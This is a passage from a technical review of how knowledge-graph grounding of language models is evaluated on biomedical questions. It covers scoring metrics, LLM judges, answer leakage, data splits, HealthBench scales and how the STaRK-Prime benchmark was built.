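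Researchers can also pool the answers to all the questions before calculating a score, which gives more weight to questions with long answer lists. If a system finds all 4 answers to one question and 10 of the 40 answers to another, its average recall is 0.63 and its pooled recall is 14/44, or 0.32.

In classification tasks, macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system labels correctly, can be very misleading in these tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drug-disease pairs are real treatments. A program that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95%, but its macro F1 is 0.49, the average of 0.97 for the "no" class and 0 for the "yes" class.

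Accuracy and macro F1 can differ more when there are many classes. *K-Paths* (2025) includes a task with 86 types of drug interaction. A program that always chose the most common type would have a macro F1 of at most 1/86, about 0.01, whatever its accuracy. The drawback of macro F1 is that it gives a class with five test cases the same weight as one with 5,000, so a few answers about rare interactions can noticeably change the score.

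Some papers measure how well the model ranks the cases, without choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no". ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true pair a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It can be high even when true pairs are rare and most of the model's suggestions are wrong. With 10 true pairs among 1,000, a cut-off that accepts eight of the true pairs and only 5% of the false ones accepts about 50 false pairs, so the precision is 14%. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves, reflects this low precision.

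*Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports PR-AUC and Hits@k for this reason, and even these two scores can rank methods differently. DistMult and TransE are both standard methods that score triples with learned vectors. On links between drugs and the conditions they treat, DistMult had the better PR-AUC (0.325 against 0.295), but TransE had the better Hits@10 (0.427 against 0.380).

### Different scores with the name Hit@k

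Papers that report a "hit" score may be counting quite different things. For System 1, four of the possible counts give four different results:

| What the paper counts | System 1 |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer is right | 0 |
| Whether any answer in the list is right | 1 |
| The share of the first five answers that are right | 0.60 |
| The share of all right answers that the system found | 0.75 |

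Papers use the name Hit@1 for both of the first two scores. *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) gives the example of a question about India's religion, where the model answers "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam", the reference answer is Hinduism, and Hit@1 is 1. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* calls this a miscalculation, which seems right, since a system could raise its score just by listing more answers.

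The third count is Precision@K. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on matching enzymes to reactions, gives separate formulas for Hit@K and Precision@K. Its Precision@K divides by K even when a system returns fewer than K answers, so System 2 would get 0.20 at K = 5 although everything it returned was right. The fourth is recall, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) call it Hit Rate in their drug-repurposing test, *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*.

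In link prediction, researchers usually score each missing triple separately. If the four right drugs are four test triples, System 1 is scored on four questions, each with one right answer. Suppose it ranks the right drugs second, third, fifth and sixth. Its MRR is the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/6, which is 0.30. But this penalises the third-placed drug for ranking below another right one, so *BioGraphFusion* (2025) follows the common practice of removing the other known right answers before ranking each drug. The ranks become 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the MRR rises to 0.42. Scored as a single question, the same list has a reciprocal rank of 0.50.

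In some test sets, only one of several right answers counts as correct. Each question in SimpleQuestions, a general-knowledge set, comes from one recorded fact. If a question asks for a film by a certain director, only the film the annotator recorded counts as correct. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) therefore reports a second score that counts any valid answer as correct, and points out that on such questions Hits@1 measures whether the system guesses the annotator's choice. A biomedical question written from the triple "ivermectin, indication, strongyloidiasis" could have the same problem, because PrimeKG also lists thiabendazole as a treatment for strongyloidiasis.

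A hit can also refer to a passage. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) counts a hit when the passage a question came from is among the ten retrieved, whether or not the final answer is right. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a similar rule for sections of documents. One retriever in its tests scored 69.4% when it returned three sections and 89.2% when it returned ten, so such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many results were returned.

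*KoRe* (2026) applies Hit@k to the model's next token, counting a hit when the correct token is among the k tokens the model gives the highest probabilities. In the earlier example, the model gave "ivermectin" 67% and "thiabendazole" 24%. If the expected answer were "thiabendazole", the result would count as a hit at k = 3, although the model would normally print "ivermectin".

### Deciding whether an answer is right

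All of these scores require each answer to be marked right or wrong first. The simplest way is to compare text. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* accepts a gene name only if it matches the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization. For drugs and metabolites, it accepts an answer if its vector is similar enough to the reference's. Exact matching rejects synonyms, while vector similarity may accept a different drug with a similar name or use, depending on the threshold the researchers set.

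Word-overlap scores give partial credit. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "ivermectin treats strongyloidiasis". The correct answer "give ivermectin" shares one word with it, for a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40. The wrong answer "aspirin treats strongyloidiasis" shares two words out of three and scores higher, at 0.67. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, gives the same two scores.

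Many papers now use a second language model to judge answers by meaning rather than wording. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) found that a model judge gave almost the same overall scores as Hit@1, 86.8% against 86.6% and 74.2% against 73.6%. The two methods may have disagreed on individual answers, but the similar scores suggest that the choice between them matters little when answers are short names.

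Longer answers leave more room for the judge's preferences. In the clinical-notes study, the judge was not told which system wrote each answer, and the order of the answers varied. A judge may also favour answers from models like itself. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general-purpose models with two commercial tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Part of their test came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The grader, GPT-4.1, and the model that came first, GPT-5, were both made by OpenAI.

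A reviewer objected to this, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the study's final version in Nature Medicine. Vishwanath and colleagues then replaced the single judge with a panel of three models from different companies. They also had 12 physicians rate answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which system wrote each answer. The physicians gave the general-purpose models between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4 and the two clinical tools 3.24 and 3.17. This is good evidence that the ranking did not come from the choice of judge.

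To test a judge, or a pair of human raters, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters grade 100 answers and agree on 90. If each marks half the answers as correct, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks 90 answers as correct, chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. When nearly all the answers are good, high percentage agreement can therefore be weak evidence that the raters' judgments are consistent.

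The physicians' ratings show the effect. Their scores were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scores, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Their average ratings are more trustworthy than any one physician's. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who make the same mistakes will have a high kappa.

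### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of the hallucination rate vary even more than definitions of hit scores. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", and calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong has a rate of 20%. One that gets 55 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 40 has a rate of 5%, though it is less useful for most purposes. When *Head-to-Tail* uses exact matching, it also counts a right answer in unexpected words as a hallucination, because any answer that is neither a match nor a refusal counts as wrong.

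Sarabadani and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains any claim that is missing from the graph, which favours systems that copy from the graph. By this rule, 7% of GPT-5.1's answers were hallucinations when it had no access to the graph, while about 16% did not match the correct set. The two figures can differ because an incomplete answer may contain no unsupported claim.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per claim or per answer. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. Most of that gap could arise because an answer contains several claims. If an answer makes seven independent claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 5.5%. Comparing one system's rate per claim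 with another's rate per answer can therefore make an ordinary difference look enormous.

A model can also make few errors and still give poor answers. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, OpenAI found inaccuracies in 11.1% of cases for its o1 model and 12.9% for o3, but o1 scored only 7.9 on the subset's criteria, while o3 scored 31.6. An answer that makes few claims is less likely to contain an error, but also less likely to include what the physicians wanted.

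### The two HealthBench scales

For each HealthBench conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

with results below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 8 points for dangerous advice. An answer that meets the first two criteria and also incurs the penalty scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 0.40. HealthBench also has a Consensus subset, with only a few criteria per conversation, all of them positive and each one validated by at least two physicians. High scores are much easier to reach there.

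Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tried to reproduce the HealthBench result in the Nature Medicine study, which gave GPT-5.2 a score of 88.0. They got 46.5 on the full set and 90.9 on the Consensus subset, and concluded that the published figure was a Consensus score. In the earlier preprint, Vishwanath and colleagues call their HealthBench results "mean consensus scores", which supports this conclusion. Averaging GPT-5.2's full-set scores over conversations gave the 46.5, while pooling the points from all conversations gave 41.8.

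Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also graded the dataset's own ideal answers, which scored about 47 on the full set and 82 on Consensus. GPT-5.2 beat the ideal answers on Consensus, and OpenAI reports 67.2 on the full set for GPT-5-thinking, an earlier model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru therefore go too far when they argue that no model could score 88 on a scale where the ideal answer scores 47. Because both the models and the grading set-ups differ, it is impossible to say what causes the 20-point gap between OpenAI's result and theirs. Their judges agreed with physicians 82.5% of the time, about as often as HealthBench's original grader, so there is no clear sign that the judges were too harsh.

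The choice of subset also affects the gaps between models and can change their order. Seven OpenAI models scored between 32.0 and 67.2 on the full set but between 88.7 and 96.5 on Consensus. GPT-5-thinking scored higher than the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini on the full set (67.2 to 64.1) but lower on Consensus (95.7 to 96.5). Grounding a model that already scores 91 on Consensus can add at most nine points, so a test there may miss an improvement that would show up on the full set.

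Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also found a fault in their own grading program. It confused the verdict "criterion not met" with verdicts it could not read, which lowered the scores without producing an error message. They fixed it by recording unreadable verdicts separately. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can do the same, and can also grade the reference answers, since an unexpectedly low score for those is a sign of a problem with the grader or the scale.

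Papers report several kinds of spread around a score. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru give a 95% confidence interval of 87.4 to 94.4 for their score of 90.9, which reflects their use of only 150 questions. *Verifiable by Construction* gives the mean and range of three identical runs, because its model-based retrieval returns different sections each time. *ColdDDI* (2026), a test of predicting drug interactions, gives the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds, the random starting points for fine-tuning a model. Scores can also vary with the wording of the question or prompt, and with the person or model that does the grading. A small spread of one kind doesn't mean the others are small. To interpret a "±" after a score, readers need to know what varied and whether the number is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

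## How to set up a fair comparison

A score describes one system on one set of questions. To claim that grounding caused a gain, a researcher has to compare systems that differ only in the facts they receive and make sure none of them gets the answers another way. Many published tests fail to meet one of these conditions, and the flaw is sometimes easy to miss.

### What each comparison rules out

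Suppose a grounded model answers 80% of a set of drug questions correctly. The graph is only one possible reason for that score, and each comparison below tests a different possible reason.

| Compare the system with | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model with no added facts | The model already knew the answers |
| The same facts as plain text | The facts explain the gain, and encoding the graph's structure adds nothing |
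| Text retrieval | Any relevant source would have helped as much |
| A GNN or graph embedding on the same training and test data | A model trained on the graph does as well without a language model |
| A plain database lookup | The answers are stored facts that one query returns |
| Always giving the commonest answer | One answer is so common that guessing it scores well |

The first of these is enough to show that grounding helps a particular model. A study claiming that graphs are a better source than text also needs the second and third, and one claiming to predict new uses for drugs needs the GNN.

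Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, ran several of these comparisons on 1,040 biology questions. They extracted a knowledge graph from a collection of recent preprints, so the text and the graph covered much the same material. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over five runs:

| What the model received | Right answers |
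|---|---|
| The question only | 22.8% |
| The question, with a prompt to reason step by step | 36.3% |
| Graph facts one step from the things in the question | 25.2% |
| Text passages | 52.2% |
| Text passages and graph facts | 57.2% |
| EvoReasoner, which searches the graph and the text in several steps | 73.3% |

Adding graph facts to the plain question raised the score by about two points. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning without any facts raised it by more than 13, so a grounded system that reasons step by step should be compared with an ungrounded model that does the same. Text passages helped far more than graph facts. Adding graph facts to the passages raised scores by another 3 to 10 points across the seven models tested, although the combined version probably also gave the models more to read.

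EvoReasoner had the best biology score for five of the seven models. Lin is also the first author of the paper that introduced both EvoReasoner and the tool that built the graph, so the method may suit this graph better than it would suit PrimeKG.

G-Retriever's test without its GNN is close to the plain-text comparison. Removing the GNN lowered the score by about 16 points, which suggests that the encoded structure helped on those general-knowledge questions.

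A language model can easily beat a weak graph-trained model. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* compares five embedding methods and a GNN at predicting which proteins a drug acts on. The best embedding method had a PR-AUC of 0.23, and the GNN had 0.56. A language model that scored 0.40 would beat all five embedding methods but lose to the GNN.

A database lookup is easy to add to the comparison, and it can score 100% on questions about stored facts. If it does, the language model may still be worth having because most people can't write Cypher, but its benefit is convenience.

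A fair comparison also includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In *BioGraphletQA*, Jonker, Martins and Matos (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. With few training examples it got 49.2% right, and adding questions generated from a knowledge graph raised this to 68.5%, a gain of about 19 points. But about 55% of the answers in PubMedQA's standard test set are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would beat the starting model by about 6 points. The improved model beats that program by about 13 points.

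### Changing one thing at a time

Research teams often build their own graph, select facts in their own way and write their own prompts. Moore, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DotRAG* that nobody can then tell which of these choices caused a difference in the answers. To test their retrieval method, also called DotRAG, they gave every method the same graph, the same 10,000-token limit and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini.

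DotRAG's abstract gives scores only for graphs about films and academic papers, and its biomedical results are more mixed. On two-step biomedical questions from STaRK, plain vector search found 54.2% of the right entities and DotRAG found 48.5%. But DotRAG returned fewer wrong entities, and GPT-4o-mini's final answers contained 37.6% of the right entities with DotRAG's results, compared with 27.0% with vector search's. The methods still differed in how many questions they were tested on. HopRAG, a slow method, ran on only 100 questions per dataset, while the others ran on 345 from the biomedical one.

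*Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (Dietrich, 2026) shows the problem with changing two things at once. Dietrich gave a GNN facts about which liver enzymes process each drug, and reports that macro F1 for naming the type of interaction rose from 0.241 to 0.532. But the model that scored 0.241 had an extra second stage, and the one that scored 0.532 didn't. With the second stage in both models, the enzyme facts raised the score only from 0.241 to 0.258. Dietrich doesn't report a score for the simpler model without the enzyme facts, which is needed to tell how much of the larger gain came from them. Only 99 drugs, about 6%, had any enzyme facts, so these facts seem unlikely to have produced most of that gain.

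### The answer left in the graph

A graph used to test fact lookup has to contain the facts being tested, while one used to test the prediction of missing facts has to leave them out. For example, if a prediction test on PrimeKG asks whether ivermectin treats strongyloidiasis, the researchers have to delete both the triple "ivermectin, indication, strongyloidiasis" and its reverse, because PrimeKG's file stores every edge in both directions and either copy contains the answer. K-Paths removes direct links before searching for paths.

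Two of the best-known test graphs for link prediction, WN18 (word meanings) and FB15k (general knowledge), had a similar fault. They contained inverse relations, such as "directed" and "directed by", so a model could answer many test questions by reversing an edge from its training data. According to *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025), this inflated the published scores, and researchers now use corrected versions.

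*KGATE* (2026) describes software that looks for three patterns of this kind. Near-duplicate relations link almost the same pairs, as when a graph merged from two databases records the same treatments under two relation names. Near-reverse duplicates link almost the same pairs in the opposite direction. Cartesian product relations link nearly every possible first node to nearly every possible second node, so a model can predict these links without learning anything about either node. The software deletes the triples involved from the training data.

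Checking only the edges for answers misses any in the text attached to the nodes. Even if a researcher deletes the indication edge between thiabendazole and strongyloidiasis, the drug's description still calls it the drug of choice for that disease. Any system that passes descriptions to a language model would include the answer, so researchers need to search the descriptions as well.

Answers can also leak through the choice of settings. *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms* (2025) criticises the common practice of dividing links into only a training set and a test set. Developers who try 20 settings and report the best test score have used the test answers to choose the settings. Choosing settings on a third set, called the validation set, avoids this. Dietrich describes only training and test sets, and reports the best saved version of each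 model from its training run.

### Questions made from the graph

Writing thousands of biomedical questions by hand is expensive, so many researchers generate them from a graph. Jonker and colleagues took connected pieces of three to five nodes from a graph called OREGANO and had a language model write a question and answer from each. They say each piece "inherently encodes the question and answer". They use the questions mainly as training data, and the method is reasonable for that purpose.

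The same questions would be much easier than real ones for a system that searches OREGANO, because the answer would always be in the graph, under the name the graph uses. Such a test can show how well a system finds a stored answer, but not how often a doctor's or researcher's question has no answer in the graph.

Filtering the questions can bias the comparison further. Jonker and colleagues removed every node with more than 100 edges or fewer than three, which cut the graph from 88,937 nodes to 41,115. In PrimeKG, that rule would remove CYP3A4, which is linked to 966 drugs. They then had a language model answer each question and reject the question-answer pair if it judged the question or the original answer invalid. This kept 45% of the pairs. It probably removed many bad questions, since a biomedical expert who didn't know the filter's verdicts rated the rejected pairs much lower. But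 it also favours facts that a language model already knows, where grounding can help least.

A search of PubMed found no relevant abstract for 5.25% of the remaining pairs. Jonker and colleagues suggest these are either hallucinations or relationships that are not yet well documented.

### Facts the model learned in training

Lin and colleagues also tested how much a model's training data can affect its score. They asked three Qwen models the same questions about films, written in March 2024, without any retrieval. The model with training data to June 2023 got 24.4% right, the one with data to October 2023 got 34.3%, and the one with data to mid-2024 got 43.9%. The last model had fewer than half as many parameters as the others and scored only 7% higher than the first on a general leaderboard, so most of the improvement probably came from newer knowledge. A researcher who grounds the newest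 model and compares it with published scores for an older one would mistake the effect of that knowledge for an effect of the graph.

HybridRAG-Bench generates a new test on demand. It collects preprints posted after the models' training data end, extracts a graph from them, picks paths through the graph, and has a language model write a question from each path and its supporting text. Researchers can run it again with later dates when newer models appear. Three people checked 100 questions from each of three fields and judged 96% of the questions answerable and 92% of the answers correct.

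But new papers also repeat old facts. A preprint about strongyloidiasis will probably mention that ivermectin treats it, and a question made from that sentence would not test new knowledge. Some questions depend more on reasoning than on facts. On the biology questions that ask what would happen if a detail were different, Qwen2.5-72B got 83% right with a step-by-step prompt and no sources, but 41% with text passages. HybridRAG-Bench also generates its questions from the same graph that the graph-based methods search, so that graph always contains the answer.

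### Graphs and question sets cut to fit

Searching all of PrimeKG can be slow. Moore and colleagues tested DotRAG on part of it. They started with 1,000 STaRK questions, kept the entities named in them, the answers, and whatever connected the two, then added random pieces of the graph as noise. The resulting graph has 54,148 of PrimeKG's 129,375 entities, and they tested 345 questions on it. They say that building the graph from more questions than they tested improves its coverage and keeps the search from being trivially limited to the tested questions.

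Adding random noise is a sensible precaution, but the noise is easier to ignore than the material it replaced. A question about CYP3A4 is hard because hundreds of other drugs are linked to it, and there is no reason for many of them to be in the smaller graph. Entities in that graph have at most 15 links on average, compared with about 63 in the full graph. Since every method searched the same smaller graph, their scores can be compared with one another, although methods that follow paths may benefit most from having fewer links. The scores are not comparable with results on the full graph. Running at least the fast methods on both graphs would show how much the reduction affects scores.

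Researchers can also narrow the set of test questions. Luo, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, built a graph of medical cause and effect and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA. They kept only the questions that matched something in their graph, and don't say how many remained. On the MedMCQA questions, GPT-4o had a precision of 85.5% alone, 86.9% with ordinary graph retrieval and 92.9% with their method.

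Those figures apply only to questions the graph covers. If it covers 60% of the full set and the method changes nothing on the rest, the 7.4-point gain shrinks to 4.4 points overall. A fair report gives the number of questions dropped and a score for the full set, with the model answering from its weights when the graph doesn't cover a question.

Two other details make the result hard to judge. The reported F1 of 0.95 is higher than both the precision and the recall (93.3%), which is impossible if it was calculated from those two numbers. The method also ranks paths by their overlap with medical terms from "the question/answers", which is leakage if "answers" means the correct answer but harmless if it means all the answer options.

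### Splitting by edge, by drug or disease, and by date

A split divides the known facts into those a system may learn from and those used to test it. Link prediction has three main kinds of split.

| Split | What the researchers hold back | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random edge | A random share of the links | Can the system fill gaps in what it knows about familiar drugs and diseases? |
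| Unseen drug or disease | Every link of the chosen drugs or diseases | Does it work for a drug or disease that is new to it? |
| Date | Links recorded after a certain date | Could it have predicted later findings? |

How the data are split can change a score a lot. Dietrich tested one model with two splits of the interactions between 1,706 drugs. In the random split, a test pair could combine two drugs that the model had already seen in other pairs, and the ROC-AUC was 0.863. When Dietrich held back a fifth of the drugs and every pair that included one of them, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.639. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost most of its advantage over chance. Dietrich notes that the second split also had fewer training pairs (49,780 against 61,044), which may account for a little of the drop.

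Holding back a drug for testing means removing all its edges from the knowledge graph. *Dual-Pathway Fusion of EHRs and Knowledge Graphs for Predicting Unseen Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) does this before training, and keeps the test drugs out of the false pairs that the model learns to reject. Even then, the training data may include a close chemical relative of the test drug, so *MolBioKG* (2026) includes splits that hold back groups of chemically similar drugs. It also includes a split that holds back whole areas of disease, since a system that does well on new drugs for familiar diseases can still do badly on unfamiliar diseases.

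Deleting every ivermectin edge from the graph doesn't make the drug new to a language model, because the model's training data will still include text about ivermectin. Only facts from after the model's training cutoff are reliably new to it. PrimeKG's data stop in June 2021, so a test built from PrimeKG alone can't include any such facts for a current model.

Splitting by date is hard because databases often don't record when a fact became known. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) recommends handling undated records explicitly instead of assigning them to a period without saying so. It also recommends keeping all measurements from one article or patent on the same side of the split.

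*Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* shows several of the difficulties. The researchers built a graph of 3,127 drugs, 1,156 proteins and 1,065 medical conditions from ChEMBL, a public database of drug activity. They trained their models on links dated up to 2022 and held out later ones. Of the 5,001 later links between drugs and proteins, 1,199 involved a drug or protein with no earlier link. They moved these into the training set, reasoning that a model can only guess about a drug or protein it has never seen. They split the other 3,802 equally between validation and test sets.

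That reasoning suits drug repurposing, which starts with known drugs. But the training set now includes some facts from after 2022, and the test covers no new entities. Leaving the 1,199 links out of both sets would have kept those later facts out of the training data. The counts are also inconsistent. The sets add up to 15,410 drug–protein links, but the description of the graph gives 11,703.

According to the abstract, the data were split strictly by date, but according to the limitations section, the links between drugs and the conditions they treat were split at random because ChEMBL doesn't date them. The researchers acknowledge that this risks leakage, so they treat the drug–protein results as their main benchmark. The same GNN had a PR-AUC of 0.82 on the randomly split drug–condition links and 0.56 on the drug–protein links, which were split by date. The gap doesn't measure the leakage,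 since the two tasks differ in other ways, but the lower score deserves more trust.

A manual check showed that six of the model's 14 most confident "novel" predictions were real treatments. One was dabigatran for pulmonary embolism, which US regulators approved in 2014. It counted as novel only because it was missing from the training graph. This shows that the model can usefully fill gaps in a graph, but not that it could have predicted a discovery made after 2022.

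Random pairs of drugs and diseases are easy to reject, so the researchers used many false pairs that had reached clinical trials without gaining approval. This makes the test harder and more realistic, although they appear to have counted trials still in progress as failures.

### A test in which the graph supplies the right answers

Sarabadani and colleagues compared grounded and ungrounded versions of five models on 150 questions. Fifty questions need one fact, 70 need several linked facts, and 30 need broader reasoning. The questions cover DrugBank, three collections about the brain and mental processes (NeuroSynth, Cognitive Atlas and BrainMap), and GDPKG-LLM, a graph of genes, diseases and drug responses.

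Each question comes with a reference query. The researchers ran it on the graphs, and whatever it returned became the right answer, after a check by experts. In the grounded version, the model writes its own query, a program runs it on the same graphs, and the system forms an answer from the result. In the ungrounded version, the model answers directly. This table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, ungrounded first and grounded second:

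| Model | One fact | Several linked facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 95% | 80% → 88% | 78% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88% → 90% | 68% → 72% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 85% → 88% | 55% → 55% | 52% → 50% |
| Qwen | 83% → 86% | 54% → 54% | 50% → 48% |
| BioGPT | 78% → 80% | 40% → 45% | 38% → 42% |

GPT-5.1 gained 3, 8 and 7 points. Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing on the questions with several linked facts and lost 2 points on the reasoning questions. These differences are based on few questions, and some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions (95% of 50 is 47.5).

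Sarabadani and colleagues make a reasonable case for the design. Earlier tests mostly used one graph, or general-knowledge questions with no matching graph to check them against. A reference query gives every question a definite answer that anyone can reproduce. Running each model with and without the graph helps separate what it remembers from what it can do with a graph, and badly written queries from errors of reasoning. Three experts classified the errors without knowing which model had made them, and agreed well (kappa between 0.75 and 0.81).

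The design works well for testing whether a model can turn a question into the right query. GPT-5.1 wrote valid queries 96% of the time, and 91% of its queries returned the same result as the reference. BioGPT wrote valid queries 89% of the time, but only 63% matched the reference result, so about a quarter of its queries ran and returned a wrong result.

The test is much weaker evidence that grounding makes answers more accurate. The ungrounded model has to reproduce the contents of particular databases from memory, and a true answer missing from them counts as wrong. The grounded model queries the same databases that define the right answers, so running the reference query would score 100% by construction. In one way, though, the test puts the grounded model at a disadvantage. When it fails to write a valid query, the system returns an empty answer instead of letting it answer from memory.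 That may be why Llama 3 and Qwen did no better with the graphs than without them on harder questions. The test had no text-retrieval version, so it can't show whether retrieving articles would have helped as much.

There is even less support for Sarabadani and colleagues' conclusion that grounding reduced hallucinations in all five models. Their tables give hallucination rates only for the ungrounded answers, from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They count only claims missing from the graph as hallucinations, so the rate for answers copied from query results would be close to zero even if the graph were wrong.

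### When the graph is wrong

The literature check by Vittor and colleagues gives some idea of how often published evidence supports a graph's edges. They chose 100 nodes of each of the 10 types in OptimusKG, leaving out the most and least connected, and took up to 10 neighbours of each node, which gave 4,708 edges. PaperQA3, an AI agent that searches more than 150 million papers and patents, looked for evidence for each edge and rated the evidence from 1 (none) to 5 (more than six papers or substantial experiments).

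The agent found some support for 70.0% of the graph's edges, including 29.3% with very strong support. As a control, it also rated 1,000 pairs that the graph doesn't link. It found some support for 16.6% of these, either because the graph lacks some true facts or because the agent accepts weak evidence. It found very strong support for only 1.4% of the unlinked pairs.

Nearly half of the unsupported edges record that a gene is active in some tissue. Such facts often go straight from experiments into databases, so a missing paper is weak evidence that an edge is false. The 70.0% doesn't estimate the supported share of the whole graph, because the sample gave each type of node equal weight. That share could well be lower, since edges between genes and tissues make up about 40% of OptimusKG and at least 57% of those in the sample had no support.

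Even a small share of wrong edges can distort a test that uses the graph as its answer key. Suppose the graph has the wrong answer to 10 of 100 questions, and a grounded model always repeats the graph's answer. The ungrounded model actually answers 80 questions correctly, including 8 of the 10 that the graph has wrong.

| | Marked against the graph | Really right |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded model | 100 | 90 |
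| Ungrounded model | 72 | 80 |
| Gain from grounding | 28 | 10 |

Each error in the graph counts twice, because the grounded model gets credit for repeating it and the ungrounded model loses credit for avoiding it. If the graph is wrong on a share e of the questions, and the ungrounded model is right on a share p regardless of whether the graph is right, the test overstates the gain by e × (1 + p). Here e is 0.10 and p is 0.80, so the test overstates the gain by 0.10 × 1.80, or 18 percentage points.

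Marking answers against the same graph used for grounding can reward a model for repeating the graph. For example, PrimeKG and the CDC's treatment page both list ivermectin for strongyloidiasis but differ on the second drug. When PrimeKG is the answer key, a model that follows the CDC has a precision and recall of 0.50, while one that repeats PrimeKG has 1.00 on both. To avoid this, researchers can take the right answers from a source outside the graph, such as current treatment guidelines. If that is too expensive for the whole test, an expert can check only the questions on which the grounded and ungrounded models disagree.

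## Results when the task is to find entities in the graph

The answer to some questions is a list, such as the drugs that treat strongyloidiasis and are broken down by CYP3A4. To answer them, a system has to find the right nodes in the graph. Developers report some of their largest gains from grounding on this task, and most of the comparable scores come from a single test, STaRK-Prime. A plain keyword search ranks a right answer first for 13% of the test's questions, compared with 75% to 77% for the best systems of 2026.

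### Where the STaRK-Prime questions come from

*STaRK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced three tests, on shopping, academic papers and medicine. The medical test, STaRK-Prime, uses PrimeKG, which has 129,375 entities and about 8.1 million relations, counting each one in both directions. PrimeKG has text only for drugs and diseases, so the team, from Stanford University and Amazon, added descriptions of genes and pathways.

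A program and several language models produced the questions in four steps:

1. The program picks one of 28 templates, such as "What is the drug that targets genes or proteins in …?", and fills the gap with an entity from the graph, here a part of the body. Every drug that fits becomes a candidate answer.
2. The program picks one candidate at random, and a language model extracts some of its properties from its description.
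3. One language model turns the relation and the properties into a question, for instance in the voice of a doctor, a scientist or a patient. Another rephrases it and adds context.
4. Several language models check whether the other candidates also have those properties. Candidates that pass every check join the list of right answers.

Some kinds of node, such as symptoms, have too little text for the second step, so questions about them depend on relations alone.

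This produced 11,204 questions with an average of 2.56 right answers each. Developers can train on 55% of them, about 6,160, and test on 2,801. Wu and colleagues measure performance with Hit@1, Hit@5, Recall@20 and MRR. They say they chose 20 for recall because no question has more than 20 right answers.

The answer lists are probably incomplete. Wu and colleagues ran the candidates picked in the second step, which are correct by construction, through the checks in the fourth, and only 92.3% passed. If the checks reject other correct answers about as often, roughly one in 13 correct answers is missing from the lists, and a system that ranks a missing answer first gets no credit for it.

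### How GraphRAFT finds the answers

Clemedtson and Shi work at Neo4j, a company that makes graph databases. In their system, GraphRAFT, one fine-tuned model writes a Cypher query for each question and another picks the answers.

Clemedtson and Shi turned STaRK's questions and answers into training queries. GPT-4o-mini first listed the names in each question, and a vector search found the nearest node for any name without an exact match. A program then tried queries for nodes one step from a named entity, nodes two steps away, and nodes that connect two named entities, and kept the best query for each question. The researchers used the resulting pairs of questions and queries to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter model that could already write Cypher.

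The three shapes don't suit every question. In *GRASP*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the released training data and found that GraphRAFT used only 56% to 63% of the training questions in the two STaRK tests it covers.

For a new question, the program lists all the queries that fit both the named entities and the graph's schema (33 for the question about X-linked ichthyosis) and blocks any token that doesn't lead to one of them. The system then runs the model's queries, starting with the most probable, until it has collected enough of the graph.

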